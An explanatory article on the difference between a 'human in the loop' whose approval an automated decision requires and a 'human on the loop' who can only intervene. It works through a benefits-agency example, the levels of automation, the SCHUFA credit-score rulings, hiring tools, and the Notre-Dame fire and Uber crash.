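# Human in the loop and human on the loop: telling a required approval from a power to intervene in automated decisions

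## What a human in the loop and a human on the loop are

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe two ways of involving a person in an automated decision. A human in the loop must approve the decision before it takes effect, so nothing happens while that person is away. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts on its own and keeps running unless the person stops it. Engineers, lawyers and software vendors use the terms for lending, hiring, medicine, aircraft and weapons, and often treat them as interchangeable.

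A benefits agency might use a model that searches the records of people receiving payments and proposes 10,000 suspensions a month. One officer would receive about 500 proposals on each of the month's 20 working days. Of the 10,000 proposals, 100 would be wrong because the claimant is entitled to the money. The officer would therefore receive an average of five wrong proposals a day, and the list would not identify them.

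The agency can give the officer one of two jobs. In the first version, the system stops a payment only after the officer signs. In the second, the system suspends every payment on the day's list at the end of the day, except those the officer has objected to. The screen and the job title may be the same in both versions. Suppose the officer is ill on Tuesday and nobody fills in. In the first version, Tuesday's 500 proposals wait and all 500 people keep their payments, including the 495 or so whose payments the agency should have stopped. In the second, all 500 lose their payments that evening, including the five or so who were entitled to them.

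In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two human roles, a gate and a switch, and define each formally in terms of cause and effect. In plain words, a gate is a human role that the process needs in order to produce any effective output. A switch is a human role that can stop, change or override an output that would otherwise take effect by itself. Used strictly, "human in the loop" means a gate and "human on the loop" means a switch.

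The decision process is the bounded sequence of steps, from input to output, in which the human's role is being examined. At the agency, it runs from a claimant's record to a suspended payment. The output may be a decision, a score, a recommendation or an action. The default path is what the process does when nobody outside it intervenes. The officer is part of the process under the signature rule, so the default path includes the officer's step. Under the objection rule, the officer is outside the process, which suspends the payment unless the officer intervenes.

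An output takes effect when it begins to change something for someone. The definition of a gate needs this idea because the model still produces 500 proposals on the day the officer is ill, but no payment can be suspended without the officer. Being on the list changes nothing for a claimant until a payment is missed. A veto window is a limited time in which a human can stop an output before it takes effect automatically. In the second version, the officer's veto window runs from when the list appears until the end of the day.

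Being in the loop or on the loop doesn't depend on how well an officer does the job. An officer whose approval is required for each suspension is in the loop even after signing 500 without reading one, a habit called rubber-stamping. Similarly, an officer with the power to stop suspensions is on the loop even if they never open the list. Human oversight is more demanding, because it means monitoring a system with the preparation, information and power to intervene so as to reduce its risks. A person can hold either position without coming close to that.

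### Where the words come from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. In a heating system, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the setting, the heater acts, the room warms, and the sensor measures again. Engineers call this a loop because it returns to where it began. A person who does the controller's work, as a helmsman does in keeping a ship on its heading, is literally in the loop, which cannot work without them.

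Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describe a shift from manual control to supervisory control. Engineers working on manual control had treated human and machine as one coupled system, which they could not analyze in separate parts. In supervisory control, computers close the loop themselves by reading the sensors and driving the machinery, while a person sets the starting conditions, watches, and makes occasional adjustments. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in while the doors are closing automatically, and presses the "door open" button. The operator acts as a switch, though the example does not use the phrase "on the loop".

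Thomas Sheridan, one of the two editors, had already helped to produce the best-known way of grading such arrangements, the "levels of automation". The levels come from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people operate remotely controlled undersea vehicles and how that work varies with the degree of automation. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the two researchers wanted to counter a popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies in the book that the levels were never meant to do so in the original report.

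A prominent early use of "on the loop" is in the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). The loop there is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of combat decisions that differs from the engineers' loop. The Air Force expected that by 2047 technology could shorten this cycle to micro- or nanoseconds, and that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of in it, watching while machines carried out some of the decisions.

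Read alone, that sentence describes someone who only watches. The power to intervene appears two paragraphs later, where the Air Force has humans monitoring operations and keeping the ability to override the system or change its level of autonomy instantly during a mission. The two passages don't fit together well, since nobody can override a single decision that takes a nanosecond. A person could at most halt the mission or tighten the limits on later decisions. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan five years later, but the phrase had caught on by then.

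The debate on autonomous weapons added a third term, "human out of the loop". *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots", sorts these weapons by what the human does. With a human in the loop, a person must set off the weapon's action. With a human on the loop, a person may abort it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon acts without any human action. The first two terms match the gate (a required approval) and the switch (a power to intervene) almost exactly. The benefits agency would reach the third if its system suspended payments as soon as the model flagged them and the officer learned of the suspensions only through complaints.

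Later writers have kept the three terms but use the middle one, human on the loop, more loosely. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) define human in the loop strictly, to mean that "no action is taken without the approval of a human". They think it suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They recommend a human on the loop where human decisions may come too slowly. This person receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. Their description doesn't mention a veto, so it would also fit someone who can advise the system but cannot stop it.

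### Ten levels, and where the role changes

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the version of the levels that people now usually cite. It separates four kinds of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated on a continuum from low to high. The agency's model, for instance, does nearly all the analysis in both versions. For choosing and acting, the scale has ten steps, set out here with the agency placed on each.

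| Level | What the computer does | At the benefits agency | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer searches the records unaided | Payments continue |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every step open to the agency | Payments continue |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen offers a choice of suspending, reducing or asking for documents | Payments continue |
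| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends suspension and the officer carries it out | Payments continue |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The officer signs and the system suspends | Payments continue |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The system suspends at the end of the day unless the officer objects | Payments stop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The system suspends and sends the officer a list | Payments stop |
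| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | The officer has to request the list | Payments stop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if the computer so decides | The officer hears only of cases that the software selects | Payments stop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | The officer has no part | Payments stop |

Most steps on this scale change how much work the officer has or how much the officer gets to know. Moving from level 4 to level 5 saves the officer from entering the suspension, and moving from 7 to 8 means the officer has to ask for the list. The step from 5 to 6 reverses the effect of the officer's silence, so that silence lets a suspension go ahead instead of blocking it. In the Tuesday illness example, nobody loses their payments at levels 1 to 5, and 500 people do at each level from 6 to 10. Baum and Laux point out that an approval requirement and a veto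 window are different in kind, although the scale places them at adjacent levels.

Levels 5 and 6 can produce the same outcomes, which may be why the break between them is easy to miss. Imagine an officer who is always present, reads every case and never errs. At level 5 that officer approves 9,900 suspensions a month and refuses 100, and at level 6 the officer objects to the same 100 and lets the other 9,900 through. Nobody outside the office could tell the difference. The outcomes differ only when the officer is absent, rushed or careless, so a designer who pictures an ideal officer will see level 6 as only slightly more automated than level 5.

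Sheridan and Verplank set out to show that automation comes in degrees, and they were right. The error lies in treating those degrees as a complete description, not in the scale itself. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, has an article on the long argument among pilots and controllers about whether operators should stay "in the loop". It concludes that the choice is not binary and that the argument is really about which level of automation to use. That is true of how much of the work the machine does, but whether a payment can stop without the officer is a yes-or-no question.

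Shneiderman (2020) makes a different objection to the scale, which is that a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. The agency example gives this some support, because the model does the same work in both versions while the officer's control over it differs completely.

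### Loose usage, and the missing loop

In everyday use, "in the loop" covers far more than gates. Baum and Laux give the examples of an annotator who repeatedly labels whichever training examples a learning system is least certain about, and a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator never sees a job applicant but helps shape a model that may later be used to judge thousands of them. The manager can change the outcome for one particular person, and may be a gate or a switch depending on whether rejections go out when the manager does nothing. An auditor who reads "human in the loop" in a vendor's brochure can't tell which of these roles the vendor means.

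*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical definition of "human in the loop", keeping "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. The paper traces part of the confusion to two senses of "loop". The normal result of a control loop is that somebody or something acts, while the normal result of an information loop, as when a colleague asks to be "kept in the loop", is that somebody knows. A director at the benefits agency who receives monthly suspension figures is in the loop in the second sense, but neither has to approve the suspensions nor has the power to intervene in them. In research on pilots, "out of the loop" often describes an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing. The signing officer could be out of the loop in that sense even though the officer's approval is still required.

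Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that decision systems have no loop at all. A robot's control loop carries information from the sensors to a controller and instructions from the controller to the machinery, and the sensors then register the result. A decision system draws information from many places, and its decision does not normally travel back to them. On this view, the agency's process is a line, with records going in at one end and suspensions coming out at the other. Describing a human as in, on or next to a nonexistent loop tells the reader little about what the human does, but it still gives an impression of safety. They call exploiting that impression "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

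They are largely right about the picture. The agency has a return path of sorts, in which a suspended claimant complains, a clerk corrects the record, and the model processes the corrected record the following month. But nobody built that path to steer the system. It takes weeks and depends on a complaint from someone who has already lost money.

The distinction between gate and switch holds despite the objection, because neither definition needs a loop. Each needs a sequence with a beginning and an end, and a fact about what happens in that sequence if the officer does not act. Wilson and colleagues include among a designer's decisions whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction, but they warn that this is one dimension among many. Two officers may both be gates, but if one sees the claimant's full file and the other sees only a score, nobody should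 expect the same work from them.

### Systems in operation

Wilson and colleagues do recognize one kind of real loop, interactive machine learning, in which people give a system feedback, the system improves, and people respond to the new version. This extends training, and they point out that nobody designs such loops to provide oversight. So they first ask whether any "human in the loop" takes part in training or in inference (running a trained model on new cases).

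Baum and Laux use "gate" and "switch" for roles in systems that are already in operation. Staff who labeled last year's benefit cases to train the agency's model may have done more than anyone to determine how many of its proposals are wrong, but they hold neither role in the suspension of a particular claimant's payment this month. The same person can do both kinds of work. If the agency stores the officer's refusals and retrains the model on them, the officer is also a trainer. Retraining may improve next year's list, but a claimant whose payment is due on Friday depends on what the officer can do before then.

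## Fixing which decision is being examined

The benefits officer's approval may be required for one decision, while the officer has no part in another that the same software makes on the same morning. Anyone classifying the officer's role must first specify the decision by writing down its output, when it takes effect, whom it affects, and where the process begins and ends. Baum and Laux say that their own definitions give an answer only once someone has set the boundaries of the process.

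Small changes to these entries can change the answer. Under the agency's signature rule, the officer is a gate if the process being examined ends with a suspended payment. If it ends when the day's list appears on the screen, the officer has no role, because the model produces the list alone. The company that built the model and the agency could therefore both be truthful if the company called its product fully automated and the agency said that no suspension happens without a human.

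A person's role also depends on where the process is taken to start. Suppose a clerk has to upload the day's records by hand before the model can run. The clerk is a required step if the process starts with the agency's files, because there are no suspensions without the upload. If it starts when the model receives the records, the clerk is not part of it. In both cases, the clerk never considers whether anyone is entitled to their money.

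Now suppose the agency also sends the list each morning to the city's housing office, which withholds rent support from everyone on it. The officer's job stays the same, but people on the list now lose money before the officer has signed anything, so the list now takes effect by itself. The officer must still approve the suspensions but has no part in the loss of rent support.

A company could get any answer it wants by moving the boundary of the decision. The best protection is to start with the person affected, ask what changed for them and when, and trace the process back from there. Once the four entries are written down, the officer's role is a factual question about how the process runs.

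### One driver, several roles

Baum and Laux illustrate the point with an autonomous vehicle. The car needs the human's confirmation before it changes lanes, so the human is a gate for lane changes. It chooses its own route around traffic, but the human can override the choice, which makes the human a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to stop it, but the human may be able to adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it brakes, perhaps within legal limits. Baum and Laux count adjusting such settings in advance as another form of being on the loop.

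In the braking case, the driver's power to intervene depends on whether the process is a single event or a pattern of events. The driver can do nothing about the car braking hard for a plastic bag this afternoon, but can make false alarms rarer over the coming months by changing the settings tonight.

Later in the paper, Baum and Laux add that the car can't set or change its destination without the driver. So the driver must approve where the car goes, but can only intervene in how it gets there. If a carmaker called both "navigation", a buyer who asked whether the driver was in the loop for navigation would get no useful answer. The carmaker could also advertise that the car never drives anywhere without a human in the loop, which would be true of the destination but wouldn't tell the buyer whether braking requires the driver's approval.

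### Whether a credit score is a decision

The car's outputs are at least clear, whereas the parties in the best-known European case on automated decisions disagreed about what the outputs were.

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments, such as repaying a loan. It bases each person's score on how people with similar characteristics have behaved, and sends the score to banks and other businesses. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the case of a woman who applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries about her.

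The woman asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and the woman appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

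The rule at issue was Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. "The decision" could mean SCHUFA's production of a score from the applicant's data, which involves no human, or the bank's refusal of the loan application, where an employee may well have to approve the result. If only the refusal counted as a decision under Article 22, SCHUFA had not made one.

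The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in Case C-634/21, identified the credit score as the decision to examine. The court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a word the court read broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which the court treated as given because SCHUFA's scoring is automated profiling. Third, the decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. For this condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

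In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The judges also saw that, under the narrower reading, splitting the process between two companies would leave nobody who had to explain the score. If the score were only a "preparatory act", the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker. The applicant could not get one from the bank either, because the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

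This is why requiring a human at the end did not settle the matter. Suppose TeamBank required an employee to sign every loan and every refusal. The bank's decision would then require human approval. But under the court's test it matters how strongly the bank relies on the score, and a signature rule doesn't determine that. If a low score almost always leads to a refusal, the outcome is largely decided before the employee opens the file. The employee's signature also doesn't add a person to the process that produced the score.

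Under this test, whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends, awkwardly, on what somebody else does afterward. If SCHUFA sends the same score to a bank that refuses a loan because of it and to a landlord who ignores it, SCHUFA has made a decision in the first case but not in the second. Baum and Laux, who cite the judgment in a footnote, accept that causal analysis can help frame the question of whether a score legally counts as a decision but cannot settle it. The law determines which output counts as the decision, and only then can anyone say whether that output requires human approval.

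"Almost all cases" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even a faultless officer at the benefits agency would sign 99% of the proposed suspensions. A high rate of agreement can mean that the human follows the machine, or that both are usually correct. Telling which requires checking what happens when the machine is wrong.

### How later courts applied the test

German courts then disagreed about how much proof of reliance to require. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split between lower and higher courts. The regional court in Leipzig accepted an abstract risk that the score would be decisive. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that it was decisive, given SCHUFA's central place in the credit market, and left SCHUFA to show otherwise. Higher regional courts wanted specific evidence about the individual refusal. The higher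 regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) held in its order *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility of influence is not enough.

The original case returned to Wiesbaden for judgment in late 2025. TeamBank had confirmed that it requested the score for every application and used it at several stages, but argued that it also weighed factors such as income and existing debts. According to PPC Land, the court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient whether or not other factors had also affected the refusal. It reasoned that TeamBank would have had little reason to use a scoring model made specially for this type of loan if the score carried little weight. The court allowed its judgment to be appealed.

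Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the problem of proof on October 21, 2026, in four parallel cases about how much SCHUFA must explain. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one plaintiff whose estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across inquiries from the same bank, with no explanation of the difference. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the court partly overturned the appeal judgments and sent all four cases back for a new hearing.

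In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the rulings, Hubrig (2026) welcomes what Hubrig calls the "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterward, courts will presume that the score caused the refusal, so applicants no longer need the bank's internal papers. Hubrig considers it a setback that people can demand a detailed explanation only after a score has had real consequences for a contract, because this turns a right to know into a tool for limiting damage after the fact.

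That is a fair complaint about access to information. For fixing the decision, though, the rule is useful because it focuses on the moment when something changed for the applicant. Its weakness is that timing proves little about causes. A bank that requests a score for every application will always have received one shortly before it refuses, even if it refused because the applicant's income was low. The presumption is best understood as relieving the applicant, who can't see inside the bank, of the burden of proof.

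All of these cases involve a scoring company, a separate business that uses the score, and the person scored. The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that three-sided arrangement when it warned about gaps in protection. The benefits agency runs its own model and employs its own officer, so the judgment doesn't automatically apply to it. If the agency bought its proposals from an outside contractor, it would resemble TeamBank much more closely.

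### Gates on one side only

A process can also have more than one kind of output and require a human for only some of them. For example, an employer might receive 300 applications for a job. A hiring tool scores them overnight, passes 20 to a recruiter and emails rejections to the other 280. The recruiter interviews people from the shortlist and picks one. Nobody gets the job without the recruiter, so the employer can truthfully say that a human makes every hire.

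That statement is no use to the 280 applicants, who were rejected before the recruiter arrived at work. The recruiter must approve every hire but has no part in these early rejections. If ten of the 280 were better than anyone on the shortlist, even a careful recruiter would not find them.

Hires and early rejections need to be treated as separate outputs, with the recruiter classified for each, because neither of Baum and Laux's definitions fits the recruiter if the process is "handling an application". The recruiter isn't a gate for that process, because 280 applications reach a result without the recruiter's involvement. The recruiter isn't a switch either, because shortlisted applications don't proceed until the recruiter acts, and the recruiter can't change the early rejections. If the employer held the rejection emails for a day and let the recruiter reverse rejections in that time,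 the recruiter would be a gate for hires and a switch for early rejections.

The GDPR's explanatory text, which the Court of Justice quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision. That example fits what happened to the 280 applicants fairly well, even though the same employer has a human in the loop for every hire.

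Some employers would avoid the automatic emails by having the tool rank all 300 applicants and letting the recruiter read from the top. No rejection goes out until the recruiter closes the vacancy, so every rejection formally requires the recruiter, but the applicant in 250th place may notice no difference. The SCHUFA reasoning suggests looking at how strongly the recruiter relies on the ranking. A recruiter who always stops at number 20 relies on it completely for everyone below.

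A one-sided gate can be reasonable. The benefits agency also has one, since the officer must sign each suspension but has no part when the model leaves a claimant alone. This gate covers the decisions that hurt claimants, and wrongly leaving a claimant alone mostly costs the agency money. The hiring tool's gate protects the employer from a bad hire but doesn't protect rejected applicants.

### A form for fixing the decision

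The form below records one output, so a system with several outputs needs a copy for each. The last line is meant to identify one-sided gates. The forms for the two versions of the officer's job at the agency differ only in the second and sixth lines.

| Entry | What to write | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Output | One result for one person or case | Suspension of one claimant's payment |
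| 2. Takes effect | The moment something changes for someone | When the system suspends the payment: after the officer signs (first version), or at the end of the day (second version) |
| 3. People affected | Those for whom it changes | The claimant who loses the payment |
| 4. Process begins | The first step that counts | The model reads the claimant's record |
| 5. Process ends | The last step that counts | The system suspends the payment, or the officer prevents it |
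| 6. Human role to classify | The person, and what they can do to this output | The officer on duty, who must sign each suspension (first version) or may object before the end of the day (second version) |
| 7. Other outputs | Results of the same system that need their own form | Claimants the model does not flag, whose payments continue without the officer seeing their records |

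## Testing whether the human's input is required

Once an auditor has specified the decision, they check whether the process needs the human at all. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, this depends on the possible runs of the process, meaning the different ways it could go from input to output.

A person is a gate if no run of the process yields an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is a switch if every default run yields an effective output, and some possible intervention by that person would prevent or change it. Baum and Laux add the words "and if, then because" to both definitions, so someone is a gate or a switch because of how the process works, not because of a job title or a line in a contract.

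The officer at the benefits agency is a gate only if the officer is necessary in every run, so one overlooked route to a suspension is enough to disprove the claim. An administrator's shortcut for suspending payments in bulk without a signature would be such a route. The requirement for a switch is weaker, because the officer needs only one possible intervention that works, even if it is difficult or no one has ever used it.

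### The definitions in notation

Baum and Laux state their definitions in words. The notation here is a restatement in simpler form.

Let x be a case, such as the record of a claimant whom the model proposes to suspend. Let h be the human's contribution, which can be "nothing". Let Y(x, h) be the output that takes effect for case x when the human contributes h. Y(x, h) can be "no output".

- The human is a gate if Y(x, nothing) = no output for every x, and some other h does produce an output.
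- The human is a switch if Y(x, nothing) is an output for every x, and for some x there is an h such that Y(x, h) ≠ Y(x, nothing).

The second half of the line for a gate is an addition. Without it, everyone would count as a gate for a broken process that never produces anything. The notation treats the output as settled once x and h are known, which assumes that colleagues and managers do what they usually do, whereas Baum and Laux's wording covers all possible runs, including those in which other people behave differently.

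### The no-response test

Y(x, nothing) has opposite values in the two lines, so an auditor can tell a gate from a switch by checking what the process does when the human does nothing. This no-response test does not require the auditor to know whether the officer is competent, tired or honest.

The test requires that the officer give no response, and refusing to sign counts as a response. The officer never opens the list, nobody stands in, and everyone else works as usual.

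| Step | Signature required | Objection allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppose the officer ignores one proposal | The system waits for a signature | The system waits for the end of the day |
| 2. Follow the case to the moment when the suspension would take effect | That moment never comes, so Y(x, nothing) = no output | The system suspends the payment, so Y(x, nothing) = suspension |
| 3. Check the other cases | The same holds for all of them, because no suspension can skip the signature | The same holds for everyone on the day's list |
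| 4. Look for a response that would give a different result | A signature produces a suspension | An objection keeps the payment going |
| 5. Classify the role | Gate | Switch |

Step 4 is easy to forget under the objection rule. If the officer's objections went to an inbox that nobody read, the suspensions would go ahead despite them, and the officer would be out of the loop for this decision. Timeouts, multiple approvers and selective referral can make steps 2 and 3 harder, but neither version of the officer's job involves them.

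An auditor can enter an invented claimant in a test copy of the system and see whether the proposal takes effect when no officer responds. They can also check what happened to real proposals on days when nobody was on duty. The agency's written procedure is weaker evidence because it describes what the agency meant to build.

Whether a human's input is required matters even when the human is present. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in April 2019. The detection system sent the word "fire", without a precise location, to a monitoring office in the cathedral. Fire alarms in France never alert the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. The employee on duty, who was on the third day of the job, phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then tried a manager, who couldn't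 be reached at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

If the employee had done nothing, the system would never have summoned the brigade, so human input was required. The employee and the guard were busy for most of that half hour, but the brigade would not come until somebody called it.

Under the objection rule, the test gives the same result for an attentive officer and an absent one. Suppose all 500 proposals on Thursday's list are correct. The same 500 payments stop whether the officer reads every file and objects to none or is away all day. Baum and Laux accept that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to those outputs. But the attentive officer would have stopped a wrong suspension if there had been one, and they regard this kind of watching as a large part of effective oversight.

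### Required, and able to change the result

People often ask for a human to stay "in control" of an automated decision. The phrase covers both whether the process needs the human's input and whether the human can change the result.

Definitions of "human in the loop" also often merge required approval with the power to intervene. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which recommends matching the form of oversight to the level of risk, defines the phrase as active involvement in which people give real-time feedback to guide or correct a system's outputs. These people can change the result, but the definition doesn't specify whether the system waits for them, so both versions of the officer's job could qualify.

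*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to several traditions that have since converged, including one from aviation, in which the human must prevent unintended harm, and one from autonomous weapons, in which the human must authorize consequential actions. A person can prevent harm by interrupting a system that would otherwise carry on, but an action that requires their authorization can't happen without them. For instance, a user with a stop button has some control over a software agent that deletes files one after another, but the agent requires the user's input only if it must ask before each deletion.

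A human is "able to change the result" if they can respond in a way that settles the case differently from what the machine proposed. Holding up the case by not acting doesn't count, because anyone whose action is necessary can do that. The two properties give four combinations.

| | The human can change the result | The human can't change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The process needs the human | An officer who may sign or refuse each suspension | An officer whose screen offers only a "Confirm" button |
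| The process doesn't need the human | An officer who may object before the end of the day | A director who receives monthly suspension figures |

People are most likely to overlook the combination in which the officer's input is required but the officer can only agree. Suppose the agency's new screen shows each proposal above a single "Confirm" button. The officer can't refuse the proposal, edit it or send it back, and the next case doesn't appear until the officer clicks. The officer is a gate by the no-response test, because no payment stops without that click. But all the officer can do for a claimant who is entitled to the money is stop clicking, which leaves that case and every case behind it unsettled until a manager finds someone else to click. The agency could still truthfully report that a human had confirmed every suspension.

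A process can require a human's input without giving that human the power to refuse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes that oversight helps to reduce risks if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to affect the system or its effects, especially the risk. An officer with only a "Confirm" button lacks it, however well informed and well meaning they are.

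*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that adopts Baum and Laux's definitions, concludes that an approval gate "passed as a matter of routine" provides no oversight. An officer who is free to refuse may still start approving routinely, while one who has only the "Confirm" button has no other option.

Someone may also have the formal power to intervene but no real chance to use it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel and could, in theory, take over. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, during which the employee had nothing to do. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction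 time. The employee took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

Whether the employee could have changed the result depends on which responses count as possible. A person relying on the warning would have had no useful response, but one watching the road would have had several seconds in which braking might have helped. The employee had been looking down at the control panel for the last six seconds. An auditor who lists the possible values of h should include only what a person could do with the time and information the system gives them. If the windshield had been blacked out, for example, the employee would not have been a switch, even with a working brake pedal.

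### One outcome and the whole process

A person can be necessary for one outcome without being necessary for the process. Baum and Laux define a person's role in the process over all its possible runs. The person's role in a single outcome depends only on the run that produced it, and they are necessary for that outcome if the run needed their contribution.

Suppose the officer working under the objection rule objects to three of Wednesday's 500 proposed suspensions. The officer is necessary for those three claimants to keep their payments, but not for the 497 suspensions that go ahead without any objection. Under the signature rule, the officer is necessary for every suspension. A visitor who saw the officer only while they were entering the three objections might conclude that the agency can't settle a case without a human, and so mistake a power to intervene for a required approval.

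When an officer refuses to sign under the signature rule, the payment continues, as it would have if the officer had done nothing. The signing officer is therefore necessary for every suspension but not for a payment to continue. Where the officer can instead object, suspensions happen without them, and they are necessary only for the payments they rescue. A claimant who wrongly loses money can tell the signing officer that the suspension wouldn't have happened without them, but can tell the objecting officer only that they could have stopped it.

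Baum and Laux hold that a switch can become necessary for a particular decision only by intervening before that decision takes effect. An auditor who reviews last month's suspensions and an official who sets the score at which the model flags a claimant both shape later decisions. In the notation, the auditor and the official change Y itself, while the officer on duty supplies h.

### Whether a veto and an approval are the same power

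An officer with a veto and an officer whose approval is required can each block the decision against any claimant on the list, provided they read the case and decide in time. The two powers differ when the officer never opens a case, because the automated decision then takes effect under the veto rule but not under the approval rule.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has used both rules for amending its treaties, as its *Conventions* describes. Under the early treaties, an amendment came into force only after a set share of the member governments, usually two thirds, had accepted it. Later treaties use "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment comes into force on a set date unless enough governments object first. Blocking an amendment to most of the technical annexes to the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) takes objections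 from more than one third of the governments, or from governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

Leaving the tonnage rule aside, the two thresholds give the same result if every government replies. In a treaty with 90 members, an amendment with 60 in favor and 30 against passes under both rules, and one with 59 in favor and 31 against fails under both. But if 40 governments accept, five object and 45 never reply, the amendment fails under the old rule, which requires 60 acceptances, and passes under the new one, which requires 31 objections to block it.

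IMO adopted amendments to the earlier SOLAS convention in six separate years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to come into force. Under tacit acceptance, amendments generally come into force within 18 to 24 months.

The earlier amendments probably failed because many governments didn't get around to replying, which blocked amendments under the old rule but let them through under the new one. Governments are unlikely to have opposed the content of those amendments, since the new convention of 1974 incorporated all of them. The comparison between the two rules is not a controlled experiment, however, because the amendments and the times were different.

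### A program that puts questions to a human

Chiodo and colleagues define human roles in another way, which leads to a different answer about the signing officer. They model the human as the oracle in an oracle machine, an idea from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause at certain steps, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer.

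The name doesn't imply that the human is always right. The developer writes the program without knowing what the human will answer, and the human may be tired or mistaken, or may have changed their mind since the day before.

The model depends on what Chiodo and colleagues call a real query. A question the program asks the human is a real query if different answers lead to different next steps and at least two different outputs are still possible afterward. If every branch leads to the same output, the answer makes no difference. The human can also reply with an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output, but they do not count halting as one of the possible outputs.

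They then distinguish three setups by the number of real queries, and illustrate each with a route planner for a driver.

In trivial monitoring, the program may consult the human, but it makes no real queries. For example, a driver enters a starting point and a destination, and a route planner shows one route. The route depends only on those two entries, and the driver can only take it or reject it.

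In endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query to the human and outputs the answer. For example, a route planner offers several routes, labeled fastest, most fuel-efficient and so on, and the driver chooses one. If q(x) is the question the program computes from the input x, and f maps each question to the human's answer, the output is f(q(x)).

In involved interaction, the program makes more than one real query, and the number need not be limited in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when they are traveling, what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming along. Each answer can affect the next question. If the first answer is a₁ = f(q₁(x)), the second question is q₂(x, a₁), and so on. The planner may end by suggesting a route, or it may recommend taking the train or going on another day.

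Mathematically, trivial monitoring is a total function, endpoint action is a many-one reduction, and involved interaction is a Turing reduction. Chiodo and colleagues mostly set aside the intermediate types. For example, a planner that always asks the same five questions could put them all on a single form at the end, so asking them one at a time adds little.

### Where the two accounts disagree

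In the oracle model, the agency's program sends the signing officer a query about whether to suspend a payment. A signature leads to a suspension, and a refusal halts the process with no output. Halting doesn't count as an output, so only one output is possible and the query isn't real. The officer's role is trivial monitoring, which Chiodo and colleagues equate with the version of being on the loop where the human can only stop the process.

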